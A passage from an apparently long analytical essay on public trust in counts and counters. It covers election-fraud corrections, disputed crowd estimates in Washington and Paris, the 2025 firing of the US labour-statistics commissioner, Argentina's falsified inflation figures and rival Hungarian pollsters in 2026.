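In Brazil, but not in the United States, explaining the safeguards worked better on most measures than quoting allies. Carey and colleagues suggest that this is because the American allies could point to finished court cases and a detailed report, while the Brazilian ones spoke just after the vote. If so, an ally's evidence may matter as well as his party.

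People can also learn the facts without becoming more confident in the count. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested the explanations again, with and without a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. Among Republicans, belief in false statements about election security fell from 41 percent to 24 percent with the warning and to 20 percent without it. But the share of all participants who were confident in the 2022 count stayed at about 87 percent, which was already high enough to leave little room for improvement. The warning did not help and may have made Republicans suspicious.

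Carey et al. (2024) describe a similar gap in an experiment by Berlinski and colleagues, in which fact-checks of specific fraud claims did not raise overall confidence in elections. The experiment did not establish whether people believed the fact-checks.

### Local officials and members of one's own party

Short videos from election officials have raised trust among members of both parties. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 8,338 people in November 2022. Some watched real videos made by officials in their own state or county, while others watched a car advertisement. The official videos raised viewers' trust in their own state's elections by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The effect ranged from 0.07 points in Los Angeles County to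 0.21 in Texas.

Participants also watched a video from Virginia, one from Maricopa County in Arizona, or an insurance advertisement. The two official videos raised trust in other states' elections but hardly affected trust in elections in participants' own states. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have reported more trust in both. Republicans responded at least as much as Democrats, and the videos also raised trust among people who had started with the least. Researchers interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* say that such explanations also raise trust in elections run by states that lean toward the other party, which matters for any national headcount.

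Explaining how officials check the count may help because many voters don't know about it. Gaudette and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 percent of voters knew that officials test the accuracy of voting equipment, while 74 percent said that knowing this would make them more confident. People are not very good at predicting what will persuade them, so the 74 percent figure is probably too high. The Maricopa video, which explained procedures, seemed to reduce belief in fraud more than the Virginia video, which appealed to patriotism, but the difference was uncertain.

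Officials can also prepare people for a slow count. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues found that delays themselves cause distrust and that explaining them beforehand protects against it.

Messages from politicians of people's own party have had mixed results. Gaudette and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Clayton and Willer, Republicans trusted elections more after Republican leaders affirmed the 2020 result. In the other, by Wuttke and colleagues, messages from Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger had no effect. In message tests, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) found that people believed politicians only if they were from their own party. People responded well to local election officials they could relate to, but officials well known among their colleagues meant nothing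 to the public.

Corrections from political allies may also become less persuasive with use because, as Carey and colleagues point out, politicians who contradict their own side on a controversial fact can lose their standing with it. Explanations of procedures don't have this problem, but someone still has to deliver them. CISA, which supplied the American explanations, no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

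### What lasts

Carey and colleagues surveyed their American participants again in December 2022 and January 2023. The statements by Republicans mostly no longer had a detectable effect, but the explanations of safeguards still reduced belief in fraud in December. This does not prove that the effects of explanations last longer, since none of the later effects differed reliably from the original ones and fewer people answered the later surveys.

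The effect of a single video on trust in elections can fade within a week. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues report an experiment conducted before the 2024 election. People watched a video on election security from the federal Election Assistance Commission, a video of Trump alleging fraud, or the first followed by the second. Trust rose after the security video, even when people then watched Trump, and fell after Trump's video alone. A week later there was no evidence of any of these effects, so repetition may decide which message has more influence in the long run.

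*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), by contrast, reports lasting gains from accurate information. Whether the effects fade may therefore depend on how much people learn, and a 30-second video may be a poor test of what a thorough explanation can do.

Corrections can also reduce trust in whoever provides them. In two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but lowered trust in the news, especially when they debunked something people wanted to believe. The newcomer in the waterworks town likewise lost trust in the pollster who called the crowd fake.

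Evidence conflicts on whether corrections make people distrust true information. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a review of nine kinds of intervention, concludes that they do not. But *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports that, in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks and similar measures could make people more suspicious of true information too.

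### From the survey to the street

The best test of official messages outside a survey is a field experiment with about 148,000 voters around Houston in 2024, described in Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. A machine-learning model had identified the voters as conservatives likely to doubt how officials run elections. From late September, a randomly chosen half received online videos, text messages, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. A month later, researchers surveyed about 6,400 of the voters. The campaign had not raised general confidence in elections or reduced belief that non-citizens vote illegally, though it may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail.

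In Gaudette and colleagues' surveys, the official videos had worked best in Texas. But those surveys included all kinds of Texans, and most of them watched the video, whereas the voters around Houston could throw away the postcard. They may have ignored the campaign, which would be a problem of reach, or read it and not believed it, which would be a problem of trust. The result does not show which explanation is right.

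Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues argue in *Inattention and Differential Exposure* that media reports questioning claims of election fraud often fail to reach the public, and that few people have a heavily skewed online news diet. Many people who believe a false claim may never have seen the correction. Carey and colleagues, by contrast, required participants to stay on each article for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it. Those who got it wrong had to read the article again.

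Distrust can reduce how many people a correction reaches. In an experiment with 302 people, *How effective are fact-checks in Pakistan and who engages with them?* (2025) found that trust affected both how well fact-checks worked and whether people engaged with them. Surveys that make everyone read a correction therefore miss the effect of distrust on engagement.

Labels avoid some of this problem because they appear on the post itself. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites figures from Meta showing that at least 53 percent of European users who were about to share a labelled post decided not to. Maldita.es is a fact-checker, and the figures lack a comparison group, so some of those users might have decided not to share even without the label.

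Greater trust does not always lead people to act, either. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 registered voters before the midterms. The experiment raised trust in elections by 5 percentage points but reduced turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that these voters felt less need to vote. Opponents of the waterworks sale might likewise stay at home once they learn from an honest poll that 70 of the 100 adults agree with them.

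### Why a headcount is harder to accept than a label

A person can accept that one story about a politician is false and still dislike the politician. A headcount may show that most of the country disagrees with her, which is harder to dismiss. The election experiments show that some people will accept even a result that puts them in the minority. But the American participants were judging a two-year-old result, and their answers could not change who was president. People may be more resistant to a poll published before a vote, while they are still deciding whom to support.

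For a headcount to work, people also have to think their neighbours believe it, and none of the label experiments measured what participants thought other people believed.

Nobody attacked the fact-checkers during those experiments either. Participants had probably heard such attacks before, so the results cover counters with damaged reputations, but they do not show what happens when a manipulator replies to a particular count soon after it is published. Boudreau and colleagues come closer to testing this, but Trump's video alleged election fraud without accusing the commission that made the security video. In Druckman's experiment, reading about the uncertainty of survey data cancelled the effect of a correction, which suggests that such a reply could work.

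To settle the question, researchers would have to vary trust experimentally instead of measuring the trust people already have. They could set up a new polling organization and ask real samples of voters about local issues on which most people misjudge the majority. Some people would first read about the pollster's accurate record, and others would read an opponent's attack on it. Half of each group would see the results in a survey, and the other half would receive them in the post and could ignore them. The researchers would also tell some people that everyone in town had received the same results. A month later, they would ask everyone what the majority thinks and what their neighbours believe the majority thinks, and invite them to sign a public petition.

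The experiment would have to be large. Under the formula, someone whose trust is 0.2 would shift their estimate by four points. If people's estimates typically vary by 25 points, detecting that shift would take about 600 people in each group. Detecting a rise in signatures from 10 percent to 13 percent would take about 1,800 in each group.

The strong claim would hold only if people who read the attack did not move toward the poll's figure at all. Trust would be the main constraint only if the good record produced more signatures than showing everyone the poll or telling people that the whole town had seen it.

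## Cases in which an honest counter was discredited

An attack on an honest counter can succeed by ending the count, even if it doesn't convince most of the public. The US National Park Service stopped publishing crowd counts after a quarrel over the size of a 1995 march. In 2025 Meta stopped paying American fact-checkers, whom conservatives had called biased for years. Many critics had a point, because the counters had made mistakes or hadn't disclosed part of their method.

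### The Million Man March

Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, called on a million Black men to gather on the National Mall in Washington on October 16, 1995. The Park Service had counted such crowds for decades. As Nuckols (2017) explains in *When it comes to inaugural crowds, does size matter?*, the agency divided aerial photographs of the Mall into a grid and estimated the number of people in each square from the density of the crowd. It announced a total of 400,000.

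Janofsky reports in *How Many Men Were There In The Million Man March?* that the Nation of Islam declared a crowd of one million before the official programme began. Many people saw the turnout as a measure of Farrakhan's influence, so the Park Service's lower figure embarrassed him. He accused the agency of racism and threatened to sue, but never did.

The count did have serious faults. El-Baz's *Remote Sensing, Controversy and the Million Man March* describes a meeting where the Park Service explained how it made the count. Its police had relied on enlarged frames from a helicopter video, along with the number of parked buses and extra Metro passengers. They had also taken sharper photographs but had no time to develop the film. The helicopter could not fly directly over the crowd, so buildings and trees hid large areas from the camera. It also made no photographic flights between 11:30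 and 3:00, although the rules called for pictures every hour and the organisers thought attendance had peaked at about 1:00.

El-Baz's laboratory at Boston University made a rival estimate of 878,587, with a margin of error of 25 percent. The team then obtained the original negatives, matched about 40 landmarks in each photograph to a map of the Mall, and lowered the estimate to 837,214. The new margin of error was 20 percent, which gave a range of about 670,000 to just over a million.

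Much of this total depended on the team's assumption that there were up to six people per square metre where it could not make out individuals. El-Baz had arrived at that figure by drawing a square metre on the laboratory floor and seeing how many people fitted easily inside. *How many were there when it mattered?* (Watson and Yip, 2011) gives four per square metre as the usual figure for a very dense crowd. Using four instead of six in the densest areas could lower the total by up to a third, to about 560,000. Roger Kennedy, the director of the Park Service, told Janofsky that nobody knew the number but that it might be as high as 600,000.

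Accounts differ on who paid for the rival estimate. Janofsky reported that week that ABC had commissioned it, while Michigan Public's *The surprising reason why the Park Service won't count folks* says Farrakhan and his supporters did. El-Baz's team announced its result on an ABC television programme, which fits the first account better. If the organisers paid, people had more reason to doubt a high figure.

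It is also unclear whether the Park Service abandoned its own estimate. According to El-Baz, it signed a statement that 400,000 was no longer final. Watson and Yip write that the agency never retracted the estimate and that other statisticians have supported it. Both accounts can be true, and the public still has two expert figures, one twice the other.

In June 1996 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that it had provided no money for counting crowds in Washington, and that organisers who wanted a count should hire a private firm. A congressional aide, Jason Alderman, had drafted the passage to get the Park Service out of quarrels it could not win. The ban appeared in only one year's budget, but the Park Service gladly made it permanent policy. Bob Langston, then chief of the Park Police, said that he had made the decision himself after the march and that Kennedy had agreed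 (Yehle, 2017, *Trump wanted crowd size from NPS, but this man nixed estimates*).

By then the agency had received many such complaints. In 1993, for example, it counted 300,000 people at a gay-rights march whose leaders claimed 1.1 million. Federal officials promised a review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Review Gay March Crowd Count*. The committee's advice to hire a private firm would not have ended these disputes, because a firm paid by the organisers has a reason to count high.

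Later crowds in Washington had no official count. In 2010 analysts working for CBS News estimated that 87,000 people had attended a rally by the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and a journalism professor who specializes in crowds estimated 80,000. Beck claimed at least 500,000. Michele Bachmann, a member of Congress, cited an unnamed park police officer for a figure of 1.6 million, so citing the Park Service still gave a figure some credibility 15 years after the march. Two months after Beck's rally, the same analysts estimated 215,000 at a rival rally by the comedians Jon Stewart and Stephen Colbert.

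Metro ticket sales supported both estimates but did not settle the argument. Riders made about 80,000 more round trips than usual on the day of Beck's rally and about 238,000 more on the day of the other rally. In *Debating Empirical Questions on the Internet*, Gunter and Best (2012) collected the maps and photographs that people posted online and found little effort to reconcile them.

Good private counts may also reach fewer people than an official one would. The Washington Times (2018) reported that many news outlets repeated the organisers' figure of 850,000 for a gun-control march in Washington that year, although two expert estimates were close to 200,000. People who heard only the organisers' figure could not decide whether to trust the expert estimates. Stopping the counts did not keep the Park Service out of politics either. On his first morning in office in 2017, Donald Trump called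 its acting director to demand more photographs of his inauguration crowd.

### Paris and its third number

French police kept counting, and organisers kept disputing the results. Muller (2015), a retired inspector general of the French national statistics institute, describes how the Paris police counted any march of at least 3,000 people. Two teams usually counted from separate raised posts. The police took the higher count and added about 10 percent, on the assumption that observers miss people. Two days later, another team recounted the march from video. Taking the higher count and adding 10 percent both raised the figure, which one would not expect from police who wanted protests to look small.

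Critics suspected that officials adjusted the police counts afterwards for political reasons. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 16065*, a member of parliament complained about the figures for a January 2013 march against same-sex marriage, for which the police announced 340,000 people and the organisers more than a million. Another question to the Assemblée nationale quoted a police trade unionist who said that superiors had always raised or lowered the officers' count to make an event seem more or less important. The interior ministry replied that the method was precise and rigorous.

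In 2014 the head of the Paris police asked three outsiders, including Muller, to examine the counting method. They watched officers count several marches, recounted the May Day marches from video themselves and tested the recount of a large march from that February. Every test confirmed the order of magnitude of the police figures. The commission saw no sign of political pressure, though Muller cautions that it directly observed only a few counts. It faulted the police for not publishing the video recount, which was probably more accurate than the figure they announced. Its members disagreed about the flat 10 percent. The police promised to adopt the commission's suggestions, including publishing all the results.

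The commission's report did not address the organisers' main objection. Two trade union federations agreed to meet the commission, and neither really had a method of counting. They believed they already knew how many people they had mobilized, and one insisted that any police figure would be political. Both would work toward an agreed count, but only if the other unions did too. A union that accepted the lower figure alone would look weaker than its rivals, so each could privately trust the police count and still reject it in public.

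Muller concludes that better counting will have little effect unless organisers come to accept it. He suggests agreeing with them beforehand on where the observers stand and how the police announce the result. He does not want the two sides to bargain over the number afterwards. He also does not want journalists to average the two figures, which they often do. Averaging rewards exaggeration, since the average for the 2013 march is about 670,000 but would have been 1.17 million if the organisers had claimed two million.

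News organizations tried a different solution and hired their own counter. Occurrence, a private research firm, had counted a march in 2008, but no news outlet used the figure. In March 2018 the news agency AFP and about 20 media groups began working with the firm, according to Bizcommunity's *AFP, Occurrence, and 20 French media groups work on accurate crowd numbers*. By 2020 Occurrence was counting for about 70 outlets.

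The firm's founder, Assaël Adary, explains the method in an interview in *Compter les manifestants* (Adary, Didier and Prévieux, 2021). A sensor in a window, often in a hotel room, counts everyone who crosses a virtual line on the street, including bystanders, journalists and plainclothes police. To test it, the firm filmed an entire march and recounted it by hand with journalists, frame by frame. A march of two and a half hours took about eight hours to recount, and the margin of error was 3 percent. The firm also tried the sensor on marathons, where the number of runners is known, and found that it counted badly above a certain speed.

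The left-wing site Initiative communiste, in *Comptage des manifestants par « occurence »*, attacked Occurrence's independence after the firm's first count for the media, which covered marches by civil servants and railway workers. Occurrence's clients included government ministries and the state railway, so it had worked for the marchers' employers. The site also objected that the unions had no right to observe the count, although candidates can observe an election count. But by the site's own figures, Occurrence counted 34,700 people in the civil servants' march, while the police counted 32,000 and a union counted 40,000. A firm trying to please the government would be unlikely to report more marchers than the police did.

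The site's criticisms of the method were stronger. Citing a report in the newspaper *Libération*, it said that staff had compared the sensor with six 30-second hand counts and found that the sensor missed 15 to 20 percent of people when the crowd was dense. They then raised the figures for the periods they had noted as dense. The 3 percent error therefore cannot apply to the sensor's raw counts in a dense crowd, and the corrections depended on three minutes of video and the staff's judgment of density. The site added that Occurrence counted near the end of the route, so it missed everyone who had left early.

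Counting at two points would solve most of that problem. Watson and Yip recommend asking a sample of people at the later point whether they had already passed the earlier one. If N_A people pass the first point, N_B pass the second, and q is the share of those at the second who also passed the first, the size of the march is

N = N_A + N_B(1 − q).

If 30,000 people pass the first point, 28,000 pass the second, and 80 percent of those at the second point also passed the first, then the march had 35,600 people. A single sensor at the second point would have missed more than a fifth of them. In a Hong Kong march in 2006, this method had a standard error of 2 percent.

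Occurrence, by contrast, sometimes used two counting points but increasingly kept to one, Adary and colleagues report, partly to avoid a dilemma if the two counts disagreed. A disagreement would have helped show how many people join late or leave early, but it would also have given critics two numbers to quote against each other. The fear of attack may therefore have made the count less accurate.

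In April 2022 the polling company Ifop bought Occurrence, with Adary staying on as president (Ifop, 2022). Ownership by a well-known pollster may reassure some people, but it doesn't address the complaint about clients, and anyone who distrusts Ifop now has a reason to distrust Occurrence too. The media's count also didn't replace the older ones, as The Local found in early 2023 that French news reports generally still gave one figure from the organisers and one from the police. According to the mathematics magazine Tangente, participants in the yellow vest protests had set up their own count, Le Nombre Jaune.

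### The firing at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment every month from a survey of employers and revises its estimates as late responses arrive. On August 1, 2025, it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He called the new figures "RIGGED" and said that she had faked earlier ones to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election.

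The revisions were real and unusually large, but they do not show that the commissioner manipulated the figures to help Harris. Trump's main example was an overstatement of about 818,000 jobs, which the bureau itself had announced in August 2024, during the campaign. A commissioner trying to help Harris would have kept quiet about it. According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

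Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the damage with an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after an event. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty, based on the share of newspaper articles that use terms related to it. The index averaged 251 in the week before the firing and 378 in the week that began with it, a rise of about 50 percent.

Some of that rise had other causes. Using earlier job reports since 1985, Bloom and colleagues estimated how much the index usually moves after revisions of a given size, which reduced the rise to 118 points. Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had also announced her resignation that afternoon. They dealt with this in two ways:

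- For an upper estimate, they compared news articles naming McEntarfer (400) with articles naming Kugler (168). This attributes 70 percent of the remaining rise, or 83 points, to the firing.
- For their preferred estimate, they took all 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty and found that 47 of them also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. This attributes 18.6 percent, or 22 points, to the firing.

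An earlier study, of which Bloom was a co-author, had associated a 90-point rise lasting a month with a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. Applying that to the whole economy for one week gives

(22/90) × 1.1% × (12/52) × $31.1 trillion ≈ $19.3 billion.

The upper estimate is $73 billion. Even the lower one is roughly 25 times the bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the rise to attribute to the firing. Bloom and colleagues do not adjust separately for that week's important trade news. On July 31 Trump had ordered new tariffs on imports from dozens of countries, to take effect on August 7. The upper estimate does not account for such events, because it attributes everything left over to either McEntarfer or Kugler. The lower estimate does account for them, but it depends on 47 articles, some of which may have been about the weak job figures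 rather than the firing.

Estimating output from newspaper articles is also unreliable. Factories tend to react more strongly to economic shocks than services do, so applying the fall in industrial production to the whole economy probably exaggerates the loss. Some companies may also have delayed investments for a few weeks rather than cancelling them. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one week of uncertainty, and Bloom and colleagues expect the doubts to last longer. If the same rise had lasted a month, the estimate would be about $84 billion.

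The $25 figure compares the cost of losing some trust with the cost of running the whole agency. It does not mean that an extra dollar for the bureau would produce $25 of benefit, so it supports protecting the bureau from political attack much more than it supports giving it a larger budget.

The study did not measure trust directly either. Some people may have started to doubt the figures the bureau had already published. Others trusted McEntarfer's figures but feared that her successor would falsify later ones, or that turmoil would make them less accurate. Markets and businesses kept using the bureau's data, as they should have if they thought it was still better than anything else available. SSRS found that trust in federal statistics fell six points over nine months that included the firing, but the fall may have had other causes.

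### Meta's break with fact-checkers

Fact-checkers rarely count people, but they act as counters when they certify that a poll or a crowd is fake. From 2016 Meta paid outside organizations to check posts on Facebook, and later on Instagram. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta also argued they had checked too much ordinary political debate, which often resulted in censorship.

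The fact-checkers may have chosen their targets unfairly. But Meta decided what happened to a post after a bad rating, so the complaint about censorship applied to Meta's own rules too. Distrust was also a weak reason to remove the labels, since Martel and Rand had found that the labels worked even on people with no trust in fact-checkers.

Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which users write. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This may increase trust, because nobody has to rely on an appointed expert. It is less promising for exposing a fabricated consensus, since people who believe in the fake majority may never approve a note that says it is fake.

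The federal government later put pressure on individual fact-checkers. In December 2025 the State Department told consular staff to check the work histories of skilled-worker visa applicants for fact-checking and content moderation, and to refuse people it considered complicit in censoring Americans. Such a policy can discourage people from doing this work without refuting anything they have published.

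### Election officials and their mistakes

American election offices use registration databases, electronic lists of voters, ballot scanners and other equipment, much of it under local control. Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026) interviewed or surveyed 50 election officials from 20 states about this technology for *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*. The title comes from a rural director whose observer watched the office upload the results on election night and admitted that he had expected a single button.

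Of the 45 officials who took the survey, 33 had seen preventable mistakes. At one polling place, workers thought they had closed the polls but had only switched off the machine, because the two buttons were next to each other on the screen. An official had to retrieve the machine and close the polls properly before anyone could read the results. Most of the officials who had seen preventable mistakes did not think these could change the final count, but most thought they could confuse the public.

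The best-known example is Antrim County, Michigan, where the first results in 2020 wrongly showed Joe Biden ahead in a Republican area. Investigators later blamed human error and software that did too little to prevent it. By then the mistake had become a central story of the movement to overturn the election. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers, found that 49 percent of the misinformation reports it processed that year involved exaggerating a real problem. Such stories are hard to correct because the people spreading them can point to something that did happen.

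Officials then face harassment in person. One told Gomen and colleagues about being yelled at by strangers in Walmart over machines connected to the internet, although the machines had no modem. Another had lost their entire staff after people harassed the employees and accused them of rigging the vote. In a separate survey in 2025, about a third of local election officials reported harassment.

Losing staff can make the next count worse. In the survey by Gomen and colleagues, 80 percent of officials said their office had someone whose departure would seriously affect its ability to run the next election. Two-thirds said much of what they needed to know was not written down. New staff make more mistakes, which lead to new rumours. Distrust can also block improvements. One official wanted software to copy totals between forms that poll workers fill in by hand, but thought voters would never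 accept it.

This cycle is plausible, but the study did not measure it. Many participants came through professional contacts and mailing lists, and officials who were afraid to talk may have stayed away. Low pay, old equipment and poor technical support also cause mistakes and resignations, so more public trust alone would not solve the problem. Still, the interviews suggest that accuracy and trust are more closely linked than in the earlier example of the distrustful town, where raising one left the other unchanged.

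Personal relationships sometimes helped. When a caller to a local radio show claimed that machines were switching votes, an election official who knew the host worked with him to dispel the rumour. A national agency could not easily do the same for every station.

### Telling criticism from discrediting

An independent estimate can show whether a complaint about a crowd count was justified. Watson and Yip give the example of a 2011 vigil in Hong Kong, where the organisers claimed 150,000 people and the police counted 77,000. The researchers judged that the 42,000-square-metre park held slightly fewer than two people per square metre.

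| Event | Organisers | Authorities | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million Man March, 1995 | 1 million or more | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Beck's rally, Washington, 2010 | at least 500,000 | no count | 80,000–87,000 |
| Vigil, Hong Kong, 2011 | 150,000 | 77,000 | just under 84,000 |
| Civil servants' march, Paris, 2018 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 34,700 |
| Gun-control march, Washington, 2018 | 850,000 | no count | 180,000–203,000 |

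The organisers' figure was too high in all five cases, ranging from 15 percent too high to nearly six times too high. The authorities' figure was a little low in Hong Kong and Paris, and less than half the independent estimate for the Million Man March. Five disputed events are not a fair sample of all crowds, but they suggest that Farrakhan had better grounds for demanding a recount than most organisers do. He did not have equally good grounds for blaming the low figure on racism, because missing photographs and an obstructed view can explain it.

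A critic who wants a better count names an error that somebody could fix, and should accept the corrected figure even if it is disappointing. Initiative communiste's complaint about the single counting point meets the first condition, and Occurrence could have tested it easily. Trump's complaint about the job figures does not, because he accused the commissioner of inventing them, and no change in survey methods could answer that charge. The unions that said they knew their turnout in advance had ruled out being corrected by any count. Motives are harder to establish, because a person can sincerely believe a baseless accusation.

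A manipulator benefits from turning a pollster's error into an accusation of dishonesty. The newcomer who trusted the pollster at 0.9 ended up 74 percent sure that the crowd was fake. If she learned that honest pollsters err 20 percent of the time instead of 5, she would be 56 percent sure. If someone instead used one mistake to persuade her that the pollster was as likely to be crooked as honest, she would be 44 percent sure.

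Counters can make themselves easier to discredit by hiding their weaknesses. The Paris police withheld their better recount, and critics of Occurrence say it did not publish its raw figures or its corrections. A counter that announces its likely errors beforehand gives opponents less to uncover, although some experiments on polls suggest that describing a survey's limits can reduce trust.

None of these cases shows how many people stopped believing a count because of an attack. They do show that a counter could often be stopped or driven out without the public losing trust in it. The Park Service stopped counting because its own leaders were tired of the quarrels, Meta could end the fact-checking programme by itself, and harassment drove out election workers regardless of what most voters thought of them. In such cases the counter needs secure funding, legal protection and staff willing to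 stay, and a campaign to raise public trust would do little to provide these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics survived the loss of its commissioner, but a government that can fire an honest counter can also choose an obedient replacement, as Argentina's did.

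## Cases in which the counter was captured or replaced

Argentina's government took over the national statistics institute in 2007 and published false inflation figures for almost nine years, but people learned to correct for them. In 2026 voters in Hungary and Serbia removed governments that friendly pollsters had shown leading. Capturing a counter therefore often fails to convince people of a false figure. It can still leave the public divided over whom to believe, and a government with enough force may not need to be believed.

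### Argentina's two inflation rates

Argentina's inflation passed 12 percent in 2005, and the government wanted a lower figure. As Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia recount in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), the government first pressed the statistics institute, INDEC, to change its methods. It wanted price collectors to record a product's controlled price even when the shop was out of stock. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 percent in January to 0.4 percent in February.

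INDEC's staff told the public what had happened, so the government lost the secrecy that makes a captured counter valuable. Soon PriceStats, a private firm, was calculating inflation from online prices, and Bevacqua was producing an index at a think tank with INDEC's old method. Several provinces also kept publishing their own indexes. These indexes used different data but agreed closely, and on average they were about 10 percentage points above the official rate. In 2011 the government fined private forecasters 500,000 pesos and later threatened them with prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, published a monthly average of the forecasters' estimates instead.

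A university had begun a monthly survey of households' inflation expectations in August 2006, a few months before the takeover, so Cavallo and colleagues could see how expectations changed when the official and unofficial rates diverged. Expectations soon left the official rate and followed the unofficial one. People clearly did not take the official figures at face value, but the survey could not show whether they corrected the figures or ignored them.

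To tell these apart, the researchers worked out how somebody who corrects a biased figure should reason. She starts with an estimate of inflation, π₀, and an estimate of the official bias, b₀. She then sees an unofficial rate u and an official rate o. Her new estimate is

π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂)π₀ + ω₁u + ω₂(o − b₀),

where the weights ω₁ and ω₂ depend on how precise she thinks each source is. If she believes that the government takes off 10 points, b₀ is −10, and she treats an official 10 percent as 20. She also revises her view of the bias. If the official rate falls further below the unofficial one than she expected, she concludes that the government is lying more.

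In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 3,138 adults. About a quarter received no information. The others read that inflation over the past year had been about 10, 20 or 30 percent, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All the figures came from real sources. INDEC's consumer price index showed about 10 percent, its measure of prices across the whole economy about 20, and its wage figures about 30. A think tank close to the government supplied an unofficial figure of 10 percent. Everyone then said what they thought inflation had really been.

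| Rate in the message | Average answer if the source was official | Average answer if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| No message | 28.3% | 28.3% |

People treated an official rate of 10 percent much like an unofficial rate of 20 percent, and an official 20 percent much like an unofficial 30 percent. People who heard a higher official rate gave higher answers, which contradicts the strong claim that a figure from a distrusted counter has no effect. But this effect didn't help the government, because the average answer among people who heard its headline rate of 10 percent was almost the same as among people who had heard nothing.

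Some of the movement was probably an artefact, because people who have just read a number tend to guess closer to it. In earlier experiments by the same team, only about half of the reaction was real learning. But that cannot explain why the same number had a different effect when its source changed. The sample is a bigger worry because it did not resemble the population. Sixty-one percent of respondents had a degree, compared with 16 percent of the population, and only 24 percent had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who won 54 percent of the national vote. Weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but people who follow the news less may have been underrepresented in ways that weighting cannot fix.

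The takeover may also have reduced trust in honest counters. Raising the unofficial rate in the message from 20 to 30 percent moved people's answers more than twice as far as raising it from 10 to 20. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people had learned to suspect any low figure, whoever published it. Between December 2012 and July 2013, the unofficial inflation rate fell by 5 points, yet expectations rose by 1. Without an experiment from before 2007, nobody can tell whether the manipulation caused this suspicion. Repairing INDEC was also slow. When a new government took office in December 2015, INDEC's new director compared the institute to scorched earth and suspended the price index. His staff expected to need eight months to produce another.

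Discounting the official figure was easier in Argentina than it would be for most headcounts, because everyone who shopped had some evidence about prices. With inflation between 15 and 30 percent and no legal way to tie contracts to it, a tenant or worker who believed the official rate could lose a good deal of money. Newspapers printed the rival figures, which differed from the official rate by about 10 points for years, and that steady gap made the false rate easy to correct.

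### Hungary's rival pollsters

People don't learn from shopping how many of their compatriots support a party. Their friends are a poor sample, and they can check their estimates against an election result only every few years.

In February 2026, two months before Hungary's parliamentary election, the polling firm Závecz had the opposition party Tisza leading Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, by 49 percent to 39. The Nézőpont Institute had Fidesz leading by 46 to 40, and the Hungarian Social Research Institute by 51 to 41. According to *Hungarian polls split on April election outcome* (Kiss and Magyar, 2026), most of the firms linked to the government did research under state contracts. The government also tried to discredit independent pollsters. In August 2025, Tamás Lánczi, the head of its Sovereignty Protection Office, accused five of them, all of which had Tisza in the lead,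 of abusing opinion research and carrying out foreign assignments.

Nézőpont and the independent 21 Research Centre both found that 35 percent of all adults supported Tisza, but Nézőpont put support for Fidesz at 40 percent and 21 Research Centre put it at 28, a difference of about 900,000 voters. Nobody had to invent interviews to produce this gap. Nézőpont's director said that his institute counted undecided people as Fidesz voters if their other answers suggested sympathy for the party. This technique is defensible because some undecided people do have a preference, but it relies heavily on the pollster's judgment. The opinion researcher Gábor Tóka doubted that differences in method could explain the whole gap.

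Tisza won the election on April 12 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. In *The Hungarian Election Polls, the Day After*, Durand and Bodor (2026) compared the result with April's polls. On average, independent and opposition-leaning firms overestimated Tisza by 1.1 points and Fidesz by 0.9 points. The American firm McLaughlin, which leaned toward the government, underestimated Tisza by 12.8 points and overestimated Fidesz by 6.2.

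McLaughlin was the only one of five government-leaning pollsters to publish anything in April. Pollsters who expect to be wrong have good reason to avoid a final poll that everyone will compare with the result, so an attentive voter could have taken the other four's silence as a hint that they expected to be wrong. Three independent pollsters also erred, overestimating Tisza and underestimating Fidesz. Two of those three had earlier assigned undecided voters in a way that helped Tisza, which outsiders could see because both firms published unadjusted and adjusted figures, at least until April.

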